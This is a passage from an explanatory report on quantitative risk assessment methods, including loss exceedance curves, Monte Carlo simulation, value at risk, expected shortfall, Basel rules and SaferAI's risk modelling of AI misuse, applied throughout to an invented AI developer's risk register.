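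They also turn a failure rate into an expected loss. In their example, a model fails 0.6% of tests in which users try to make it infringe copyright. Allowing for how often users try this and how rarely anyone sues, they estimate that these failures would cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year. The estimate uses a typical award of about $32,000, but their high-severity case, two standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale, is $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few huge awards raise the average to about $400,000. The expected cost would then be about 13 times as high, so even a careful numerical estimate can miss most of the risk if it uses a typical loss instead of the average.

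### Ranking harms without numbers

Some researchers argue that AI risk assessment should rely on ordinal scales, which require only a ranking of harms, because numerical severities are unreliable. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. They also cite evidence that curators of an AI incident database often gave different severity ratings to the same incident.

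They applied this idea to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They ranked nine groups of affected people, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. They then scored each type of harm between 0 and 1, with higher scores when more of the harm fell on highly ranked groups. Political and economic harm scored 0.85, physical harm 0.73 and financial harm 0.51.

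However, the score depends on more than the order of the groups. With nine groups, it equals (average rank − 0.5) / 9. Averaging the ranks treats every step between neighbouring groups as equally large, the assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. Suppose one type of harm always falls on the group ranked 5, and another falls half the time on the group ranked 1 and half on the group ranked 8. The first has the higher average rank, 5 against 4.5. But if harm to the groups ranked 1, 5 and 8 counted as 1, 10 and 100, the second would be about five times as bad.

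The method also ranks harms by who suffers, regardless of how much. Under its ordering of groups, a false rumour that annoys the general public counts for more than an accident that kills a thousand users. Vei and colleagues say the ordering is only an illustration and others can choose their own. Their results barely changed when they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups. But across all possible orderings, the score for political and economic harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86, so the choice of ordering can decide the result.

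Ordinal judgements are still useful for sorting past incidents if the method uses only the ranking. For example, a regulator could count the incidents that caused bodily harm or worse without deciding how much worse a death is than an injury. But for risk D, that count would stay at zero until the catastrophe happened.

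## Monte Carlo simulation and loss exceedance curves

Critics of the matrix most often propose replacing it with a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing more than any given amount in a year. A limit such as "no more than a 0.1% chance a year of causing over 1,000 deaths" is one point on such a graph. Analysts usually produce the curve with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer randomly generates thousands of possible years and adds up the losses in each.

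### Risk as a curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used their three questions about risk to define it as a complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would cause. The scenarios must not overlap, but the invented AI developer's four risks can all happen in the same year, so its list would need 16 scenarios, one for each combination.

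An analyst can build a loss exceedance curve by sorting scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They regard the whole curve as the risk, since the average gives too little information.

A curve may not show which of two risks is worse. The copyright settlement is more likely than risk D (catastrophic misuse of a model) to cost over $100 million, but D is more likely to cost over $1 billion. To rank them, someone has to decide how much more the larger losses matter. With a matrix, whoever assigned numbers to the bands has already made that decision.

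Nuclear engineers used such graphs before Kaplan and Garrick wrote their definition. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit curve for reactors in 1967. Farmer plotted the probability of an accident against the radioactive iodine it would release. A limit based only on expected harm would allow an accident ten times as large if it were a tenth as likely. Farmer set a stricter limit than that for the largest accidents because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

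### How the simulation works

The consultant Douglas Hubbard and the security executive Richard Seiersen adapted this approach for companies in a book on cybersecurity risk. One chapter, *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, published on O'Reilly's platform, describes their simplest method as a one-for-one substitution for the parts of a matrix. A probability replaces the likelihood rating, and a range of losses replaces the impact rating. The procedure has five steps:

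1. For each risk, experts state an annual probability and a 90% interval from L to U, meaning that they are 90% sure the loss would fall between those amounts.
2. The analyst converts the interval into a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The bell curve's centre is (ln L + ln U)/2 and its standard deviation is (ln U − ln L)/3.29. The divisor is 3.29 because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
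3. The computer draws a random number to decide whether each event happens in a given year, and draws a cost from the distribution for each event that does.
4. It adds up the year's costs.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, often 10,000 times, and counts the share of years in which the total exceeded each amount.

Suppose the developer's staff are 90% sure that a data breach would cost between $10 million and $360 million. With costs in millions of dollars, the logarithms of the two limits are 2.30 and 5.89, so the centre is 4.09 and the standard deviation is 1.09. The median cost is e^4.09, or $60 million. In one simulated year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.08. This is below 0.15, the probability of a breach, so a breach happens. The computer then draws a cost 1.2 standard deviations above the centre, or about $222 million.

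*The Rapid Risk Audit*, another of the O'Reilly chapters, covers calculating a single average loss and running a simulation, both of which need only a spreadsheet. Some risk registers don't need a simulation because their loss distributions can be combined exactly. Understanding Uncertainty's *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* explains how to do this for two distributions, by finding every pair of losses that adds up to a given total and summing the probabilities of those pairs. Simulation helps when there are too many combinations to list.

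### The developer's curve

With fixed losses and independent risks, the developer can calculate its curve by hand. It avoids every loss in 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.995 = 23.7% of years, so the chance of at least one loss in a given year is 76.3%. The table gives other points on the curve and compares them with limits a board might set.

| Loss in a year | Probability | Board's limit | Risks that could cause it |
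|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 76.3% | none | A, B, C, D |
| Over $10 million | 40.8% | 50% | B, C, D |
| Over $100 million | 30.4% | 35% | C, D |
| Over $1 billion | 0.5% | 1% | D |
| Over $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.01% | D |

Beyond $365 million, the combined cost of the other three risks, the curve reflects only D and stays at 0.5% up to $500 billion. D scored lowest on the heat map, but here it exceeds the board's last limit by a factor of 50.

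The board would miss this if its limits stopped at $1 billion, because the company is within all the limits up to that amount. The board also needs the figures in a table or on a logarithmic scale, because a linear axis long enough to include D would squeeze the other three risks into its first thousandth. The survey of ecologists found that logarithmic graphs are harder to read, so a table may be better for the board.

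Using ranges instead of single values for the losses changes the results. Suppose the company uses the breach interval above, expects a copyright settlement to cost between $100 million and $900 million, and estimates D's loss at between $50 billion and $5 trillion. The median losses are the same as before, but the chance of losing over $1 billion rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%, above the board's 1% limit, because some simulated settlements now cost that much. The largest outcomes pull D's average loss far above its median, to $1.3 trillion, which raises its expected annual loss from $2.5 billion to $6.7 billion.

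A company can draw a new curve for each safeguard it is considering. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* translates Hubbard and Seiersen's model into another modelling program. The model compares one curve without safeguards, one with them and one for the company's tolerance. In the fixed-loss register, the outage safeguard, which the original matrix favoured, cuts the chance of an outage from 60% to 45%. This lowers the chance of any loss to 67.4% but does not affect the rest of the table. Halving D's probability lowers the last two figures to 0.25% and barely changes the others.

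Kaplan and Garrick would object to judging the curve against a limit. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits and refuses even a small risk if the same benefits are available more safely. Limits are still useful to a board that can't compare every option, but the board should not assume that a risk within the limits is too small to justify a cheap safeguard.

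### Does it improve decisions?

Hubbard's criticism of matrices goes further than Cox's. A 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, quotes him as calling all scoring methods "borderline or worthless" and possibly worse than unaided judgement. He found that 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, so changing one answer by one step could greatly affect how a risk was classified relative to others.

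According to the post, Hubbard accepts some scores. He cites work by Dawes showing that simple weighted scores can predict better than clinicians' intuition, provided that people check the predictions against what happens. He objects to methods that nobody has checked. In a comment below the post, he warns that even an ineffective method can have a strong placebo effect that convinces its users it works.

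The same warning applies to simulation. Mattson and Carlsson (2019) built a cybersecurity risk tool that uses Monte Carlo simulation and tested it in a workshop with one organization, which found it useful. This result is encouraging, but Hubbard would not consider the same evidence enough to justify using a risk matrix.

No published experiment seems to have compared the quality of decisions made by similar groups that assessed the same risks, some with a matrix and others with a simulation. Hubbard and Seiersen say there is evidence that their methods measurably improve risk assessments. Better assessments should help with decisions, but a board can still ignore a good loss exceedance curve. For now, the case for simulation depends on its better arithmetic and on evidence about its components, especially the training of the people who supply the estimates.

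### Training the estimators

Untrained people tend to state 90% intervals that are too narrow, so far fewer than 90% of the correct answers fall inside them. Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, describe this as a very robust finding. Hubbard and Seiersen agree, but claim in *Calibrated Estimates* that most people can learn to assign probabilities very well.

Trainers use practice questions with known answers and the equivalent bet, a measurement technique included in O'Reilly's *Measuring and Managing Information Risk*. An assessor chooses between a bet that wins a prize if the true value falls inside her 90% interval and a spin of a wheel with a 90% chance of winning the same prize. If she prefers the wheel, her interval is too narrow.

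Controlled studies support a more modest claim than Hubbard and Seiersen's. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. This is a good result for so little training, but football forecasters find out every week whether they were right, and people estimating catastrophic risks rarely do.

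Calibration is also only part of good judgement. A forecaster who gives every risk the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated yet unable to tell which risks are more likely. Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve this second skill, called discrimination. Feedback about the subject matter improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. A developer would therefore need to give its experts both kinds of feedback.

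Practice on one kind of estimate may not carry over to another either. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran had people estimate the likelihood of values across the whole range of possible outcomes. This improved the intervals they later gave for other questions in some experiments but had no effect in one condition.

Intervals that are too narrow cause the largest errors in estimates of extreme losses. The developer's 90% interval for the cost of a breach, $10 million to $360 million, implies a 0.5% chance that a breach costs over $1 billion. If the staff's 90% intervals in fact contain the true value only half the time, the lognormal distribution must be much wider, and the chance rises to 14%.

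### Insurance and cyber risk

Insurers have long used simulation for catastrophes because their own claims records are too short. Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* notes that insurers paid $1.6 billion for property damage from catastrophes in 1984, while researchers estimated that losses in a year could exceed $16 billion. Clark proposed using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the distribution of such losses. Modern catastrophe models simulate events such as hurricanes and estimate the damage to each insured building. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* explains that the company draws a loss exceedance curve by ranking the simulated losses from largest to smallest and dividing each rank by the number of simulated years. The largest loss in 10,000 years therefore has an exceedance probability of 0.01%.

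Even these models produce wide ranges. AIR Worldwide's *Real-Time Catastrophe Loss Estimates* describes an estimate for one unfolding catastrophe whose 90% range ran from $300 million to $11 billion in insured losses. Hurricane modellers have about a century of records and a good understanding of the weather. The developer has nothing comparable for D, so its range should be wider still.

In cybersecurity, the best-known method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the FAIR Institute promotes. FAIR separates how often a loss happens from how much each one costs. Lefler, in *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, models the number of events in a year with a Poisson distribution and the cost with a lognormal one. The Poisson distribution suits independent events that happen at a steady average rate, and it allows for several outages in one year, which the developer's register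 does not. Lefler describes multiplying the two draws, but this assumes that every outage in a year costs the same, which exaggerates the spread of the totals. Drawing a separate cost for each event avoids this.

The FAIR Institute's free training tool has offered loss exceedance charts since 2018 (Smith, 2018). Readers of such a chart can still ignore the most extreme losses. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, published by ISACA, an association of technology auditors, includes a curve that gives a ransomware attack a 60% chance of costing over $20 million and a 20% chance of costing over $60 million. It treats $95 million as a worst case, though an attack has just under a 10% chance of costing more. A lognormal distribution fitted to those figures gives a 1% chance of losing over $270 million. These probabilities are for a single attack, so a company must multiply them by the annual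 chance of an attack before comparing them with annual limits.

### Where the simulation is least reliable

A simulation estimates rare losses from very few simulated years. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand annual probability, 10,000 runs will include it about ten times. The standard deviation of that count is about √10, or 3.2, so the estimate is typically off by about a third. Reducing the error to 3% takes about a million runs, which a computer can easily do, but some tools use far fewer. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation* gives a figure of 1,000 runs for the company's Risk360 service. A simulation of that size has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand event.

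The average can also be unreliable when it depends on a few enormous losses. In a worked example on a personal website, jabenninghoff's *RQ Prototype*, experts expected about one cybersecurity breach every four years, with an average 90% interval of $1,850 to $44.25 million per breach. A lognormal distribution with those limits implies an expected loss of about $8.1 million a year. The simulation in its companion page, *RQ Demo*, averaged only $5.9 million, although its results for the other two risks match the experts' figures to within about 1%. The simulation probably included too few of the largest breaches, since half of the expected loss comes from breaches costing over $3.4 billion, which are about one breach in 900.

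More runs would correct that error but not a wrong choice of distribution. The developer could fit a Pareto distribution instead of a lognormal one to its interval for breach losses, and 5% of losses would still fall below $10 million and 5% above $360 million.

| Distribution of breach costs | Median | Average | Chance of over $1 billion | Chance of over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $60 million | $109 million | 0.5% | about 1 in 760,000 |
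| Pareto | $22 million | infinite | 2.2% | about 1 in 310 |

Both distributions fit the interval the experts gave. Asking for a median as well would help choose between them, but it would not determine the shape of the tail above $360 million. If the company uses the lognormal distribution because it is the default in a spreadsheet, the apparent danger of the largest breaches will depend on that default.

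A simulation also cannot sample an event that nobody listed, and NIST warns that a risk missed at the start will be left out of the later analysis. When critics of nuclear power raised a version of this objection, Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that every alternative to a reactor has unforeseen scenarios too, so their existence alone is not enough to reject reactors. But a new technology probably has more unforeseen scenarios than a familiar one.

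They also proposed adding a row for "other" scenarios, a practice that TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches. The analyst estimates the row's probability with Bayes' theorem, updating an initial estimate with the evidence that none of these scenarios has happened yet. For a developer with ten years of operation, that evidence is weak, and it doesn't help estimate the size of the loss. If the developer added an "other" row identical to D, its chance of losing over $1 billion would double to about 1%. That figure would be a guess, but omitting the row is equivalent to assuming that the probability of "other" scenarios is zero.

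### The charge of false precision

Nuclear engineers have produced badly misleading probabilities. Wellock describes a 1969 dispute over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail during a routine fault. The manufacturer General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, an adviser to the US regulator who favored the higher estimates, had allowed for common causes, such as a manufacturing defect that disabled every backup at once. Such a defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

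The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full probabilistic assessment of accidents at US nuclear power plants, had a similar problem. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), limited data made the study's calculations uncertain, but its summary presented very low accident probabilities with unwarranted confidence. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. The study's reputation later recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to that year's accident at Three Mile Island. Its account of how reactors could fail was therefore useful, even though its overall accident probabilities were unreliable.

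Kaplan and Garrick address overconfidence by drawing several curves. If the company is unsure how often an event happens, it can give a probability distribution for the frequency and draw a curve for each of several values. Similarly, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Risk Analysis Results* describes a graph with a shaded 90% band around the curve and a dotted line for the tolerable risk.

For risk D, the developer's plausible range was 0.05% to 5% a year. If the company treats that range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median frequency is 0.5% and the average is 1.3%. Kaplan and Garrick's method uses the average as the probability for the coming year, so accounting for the uncertainty gives an estimate more than double the median.

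Sensitivity analysis tests whether such differences matter by changing one input at a time and checking whether the decision changes. With the fixed losses in the developer's table, D's probability is five times the board's 0.01% limit for losses over $100 billion at the bottom of its range and 500 times the limit at the top. The board must therefore reduce the risk or change the limit wherever in that range the probability falls. But the company meets the 1% limit for losses over $1 billion if D's probability is 0.5% and breaks it if the probability is 5%. If the board's decision depends on that limit, better evidence about D could be worth paying for.

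## Value at risk and expected shortfall

A loss exceedance curve gives a board many probabilities, but a limit or a regulation often needs a single number. Banks have mainly used two such numbers, value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). VaR is the loss that a company has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a stated period. ES is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%.

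### Two numbers from one curve

Let L be the total loss in a year and α the stated probability. VaR(α) is the smallest amount x for which

P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

ES is the average of VaR over every level from α up to 100%:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

If the losses are fixed and the risks are independent, the invented AI developer loses $360 million or less in 96.8% of years and $365 million or less in 99.5%. The 99% VaR is therefore $365 million. In half of the worst 1% of years, risk D (the catastrophic misuse of a model) happens and the company loses about $500 billion. In the other half, it loses $365 million. The 99% ES is the average of these two losses, about $250 billion.

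| Level | VaR | ES | VaR if D is ten times worse | ES if D is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $305 million | $50 billion | $305 million | $500 billion |
| 97.5% | $365 million | $100 billion | $365 million | $1 trillion |
| 99% | $365 million | $250 billion | $365 million | $2.5 trillion |
| 99.9% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |

The 99% VaR stays the same when D's loss grows tenfold, because it depends on how often the company's losses exceed $365 million, not by how much. At 99.9%, VaR exceeds $500 billion. Whoever chooses the confidence level therefore decides whether the catastrophe affects VaR.

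The confidence level works much like the edge of a likelihood band. If D's probability rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, the 99% VaR would jump from $365 million to $500 billion, while the ES would rise only from $450 billion to $500 billion. Further increases in D's probability would barely change either measure, since D would already account for all of the worst 1% of years.

A manager with a VaR limit can exploit the cutoff. Suppose the developer earns a fee by guaranteeing another company against an unrelated $100 billion loss with a 0.4% annual probability. The developer's 99% VaR is still $365 million, but its ES rises to about $290 billion. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation, and its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists an incentive to take on tail risk among the faults of the VaR rules then in force.

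Definitions of ES also differ slightly. The banking rules published by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) define it as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. Only D exceeds $365 million, so this definition gives $500 billion for the developer instead of $250 billion. The two definitions give the same result when losses vary smoothly, but a company with a short list of fixed losses needs to choose one.

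Despite its large figures, ES adds little to this register. D's expected loss is $2.5 billion a year, and dividing that by 1%, the share of worst years that ES averages over, gives $250 billion. As long as D's annual probability is below that share, ES is little more than D's expected loss divided by 1%, so the dispute over whether an average can represent ruin also applies to ES.

### Diversification and coherence

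VaR can rise when a company spreads its risks. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing $100. Each loan has a 95% VaR of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. Together they lose nothing only 92.16% of the time, so their combined VaR is $100. If the bank instead made one loan with a 4% chance of losing $200, its VaR would be zero. A VaR limit would therefore favour the single large loan, although the most likely loss, if a loss occurs, is twice as large.

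The same reversal affects the earlier example of 50 risks, each with a 1% annual chance of costing $100 million. If the risks are independent, their combined 99% VaR is $300 million. If one event triggers all 50, the VaR is zero, because exactly 99% of years have no loss. The 99% ES ranks the two cases correctly, at about $320 million and $5 billion.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent:

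- Monotonicity: a portfolio that loses at least as much as another in every scenario has at least as much risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed sum of cash reduces the risk by that sum.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every position doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: two portfolios held together have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity, as the loans show. Subadditivity matters to any company that sets limits by department, because it guarantees that the company's total risk stays within the sum of those limits. Two departments could each report a VaR of zero and still expose the company to a loss.

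ES has all four properties. It is subadditive because, in the worst 1% of years for two departments combined, neither department's average loss can be higher than its average in its own worst 1%. The combined ES is therefore no more than the sum of their separate ES figures. For the two loans, the 95% ES is $80 each and $103.20 together, compared with $160 for the single large loan.

The axioms can be disputed. A bank that owns ten times as much of a rarely traded bond may have more than ten times the risk, since selling the bonds would drive down their price. VaR is subadditive when losses jointly follow a bell curve, so its failure to be subadditive in other cases matters less for a portfolio of shares than for loans or catastrophes, where losses jump from nothing to a large sum.

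### Checking the estimates

Supervisors backtest a bank's model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. This is simple for VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its daily trading results with its one-day 99% VaR over 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than the VaR. A correct model has 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone that raises the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more in a red zone.

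Even this test is weak. If days are independent, there is an 11% chance that a correct model falls outside the green zone, and a 44% chance that a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions falls inside it. The developer's VaR covers a year rather than a day, so collecting 250 results would take 250 years.

Counting exceptions cannot test ES, which also depends on the size of each loss. Comparing ES forecasts is more fundamentally difficult because it requires a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true value. Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that no such rule exists for ES. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has such a rule. For an average, the rule can be squared error. For a 99% VaR, the rule penalizes each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast 99 times as heavily as each dollar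 by which it falls short.

No scoring rule can make the true expected shortfall (ES) the best forecast in every situation. For example, a certain loss of $10 million has a 99% ES of $10 million, and so does a 0.5% chance of losing $20 million. If a coin toss decides which of the two a company faces, a quarter of its worst 1% of cases cost $20 million and the rest cost $10 million, so the ES is $12.5 million. But a scoring rule that made $10 million the best forecast for each situation would also make it the best forecast for the coin toss, because any forecast's average score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two situations.

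*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proved that, under mild conditions, a scoring rule exists for VaR and ES reported as a pair. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) used this result to propose a test of which of two forecasting methods is better. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that a supervisor can use the test only if each method supplies both VaR and ES.

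Analysts can also check a single ES model without comparing it to another. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests ES indirectly by checking VaR at several levels at once, and Sherif's *Expected shortfall* reports three methods from researchers at the financial data company MSCI. The claim that nobody can backtest ES is therefore too strong.

The shortage of data is harder to overcome. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that once the VaR is fixed, ES is an ordinary average of the losses at or beyond it. At the 99% level, a year of trading provides two or three such losses, but the developer would expect only one per century. Until one occurs, its ES depends almost entirely on its guess about D. If D's loss could be anywhere from $50 billion to $5 trillion, the 99% ES could be from $25 billion to $2.5 trillion.

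ES can also be infinite, because a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average. The Pareto distribution fitted to the staff's estimates of breach costs has such a tail, so the register's ES would be infinite even without D. An infinite ES would warn the board about the tail, but the board could not use ES to compare two safeguards that both left it infinite.

### Basel's change for trading losses

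Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. For market risk, the risk that traded assets lose value, banks could base this capital on their own models of ten-day 99% VaR. The 2008 financial crisis showed that they held too little. In 2012, the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with ES, mainly because VaR could not capture tail risk, and it later adopted the change (Basel Committee, 2016).

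The new level is 97.5%. The Committee expected ES at this level to provide broadly the same coverage as a 99% VaR, with more stable results. The two measures nearly match for a bell curve centred on zero, where the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES is 2.34. For the developer's register, however, the 99% VaR is $365 million and the 97.5% ES is $100 billion. The two measures are equivalent only when the tail is thin, and regulators then have little reason to prefer ES.

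The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calibrate ES to the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2007. For risks with too little price data to model, banks must use a stress scenario instead. A bank that cannot produce a scenario its supervisor accepts must assume the maximum possible loss.

Supervisors still backtest these models with VaR. Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, objects that this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for adopting ES. VaR is also still used to set the capital charge for default risk, at a level of 99.9% over one year. The Committee admits that standard backtesting cannot directly validate a model at that level. It tells banks to use indirect checks, such as stress tests and sensitivity analysis, and to include events worse than any they have experienced.

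Few banks may end up using ES to calculate their capital requirements. They can instead use a standardised approach with weights set by regulators, which the Committee also planned to derive with an ES method. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that the Bank of Montreal and UBS have both chosen the standardised approach. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted temporary changes that would soften the effect of the market-risk rules for three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or member states objected (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that this relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. Risk managers expect further reform to help only slightly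 (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

### Basel's retreat on operational losses

The Basel Committee went further with operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. The developer's outage, breach and copyright settlement would all count. Under its *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank's capital requirement equalled its own model's estimate of the 99.9% VaR over a year, the annual loss expected to be exceeded in only one year in a thousand.

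The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed replacing these models with a formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. It cited the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and eroded confidence in their reported capital. The final reforms, in the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), also aimed to reduce excessive variation between banks. By August 2026, the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* contained only the standardised approach.

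US regulators have given a reason that applies more directly to rare events. They found that limited data and subjective estimates of tail losses led to unjustified differences in capital between firms with similar risks, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

The formula gives two banks with the same finances and loss records the same charge, even if one is exposed to a far larger loss that has not happened yet. Countries can choose whether to use past losses in the calculation, according to ORX, an association for operational risk managers.

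The Committee rejected banks' models only as a way to set minimum capital, and banks could still use them for other purposes. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* describes their continued use in the additional capital assessments that supervisors review bank by bank. ORX (2024) reports that many banks saw an opportunity to adapt them for everyday risk management.

### What this suggests for AI

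Banks had records of operational losses and still produced estimates that regulators could not compare. AI developers have no such records for risk D. If a developer's obligations depended on its own estimate, it would have the same reason as a bank to prefer a low one. A regulator would therefore be unwise to base a developer's required safeguards on the developer's own estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year harm.

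A regulator could allow such estimates but set a minimum, as the Basel Committee does for default risk. Its rules do not let a bank put any borrower's annual chance of default below 0.03%, however safe the borrower looks. If the same minimum applied to risk D, a developer that claimed a one-in-a-million chance would have to use 0.03%, which would raise the expected loss from $500,000 to $150 million a year. The regulator would have to justify the minimum, but only once for all developers.

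Basel's solution of replacing the risk model with a simple formula cannot be used for D. Income and past losses are a tolerable guide to a bank's routine operational losses, but a formula based on them would assign almost no risk to a small developer with a dangerous model and a clean record.

Bank capital pays for losses after they occur, so a bank regulator needs an amount in money. No developer could hold enough capital to cover D, and money would not restore the lives lost. A regulator trying to prevent D, by contrast, needs to know which safeguards reduce its probability most. A model too unreliable to set a capital requirement might still be used to identify them if the safeguards ranked the same under all of its plausible assumptions.

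## Quantitative risk models for advanced AI

Most AI developers rely on capability thresholds, which do not measure how much harm a model will cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that harm. The method treats a harm as the end of a sequence of events. It estimates how likely each event is without AI, and then how much AI changes that likelihood.

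### From a scenario to a number

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues considered categories that give 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to make easier.

The second step splits each scenario into the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the steps an attempt must complete, and the damage if it succeeds. Narrow attack steps are easier to match with a particular AI test. But if experts each imagine a different route through a narrow step, their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

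Next, analysts use incident reports and past rates to estimate a baseline, which is the value of every number in a world without useful AI. To check whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but one reviewer and three errors make a very small test.

The fourth and fifth steps connect the scenario to AI benchmarks. Experts suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that an analyst can later use a new model's benchmark score to look up an estimate. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then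 revise them. For each number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried using a language model to simulate the experts. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines all the estimates.

### A three-step example

Suppose the invented AI developer wants to check the 0.5% annual probability it gave risk D, catastrophic misuse of a model. It considers one scenario, in which a group has to acquire the means for an attack, avoid detection and then cause mass harm. Each group tries once a year, and a successful attack causes $500 billion in losses.

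| | Without AI | With the developer's model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 5 | 10 | × 2 |
| Step 1: acquire the means | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Step 2: avoid detection | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Step 3: cause mass harm | 2% | 2% | none |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.02% | 0.06% | × 3 |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 0.1% | 0.6% | × 6 |
| Expected annual loss | $500 million | $3 billion | × 6 |

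Each step's probability is conditional on the group having completed the earlier steps, so the developer can multiply the probabilities. The model adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability and $2.5 billion to the expected loss, which matches the entry for risk D in the register. The heat map would not show this sixfold increase in probability, because 0.1% and 0.6% both get a likelihood rating of 1.

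Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four estimates in the AI column (the number of groups and the three steps) is within a factor of two of the truth. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the 90% range is about 0.15% to 2.4% for the annual probability and $750 million to $12 billion for the expected annual loss.

That range describes the average loss, not the possible losses in a particular year. Murray and colleagues hope to support claims such as "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but their simulation varies only the estimates and omits random variation between years, so X would be the probability that average annual damage exceeds $Y. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. This limitation matters for risk D, which is a concern entirely because of its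 tail.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The same team tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack, from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock up and steal data to extort money. Even that required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

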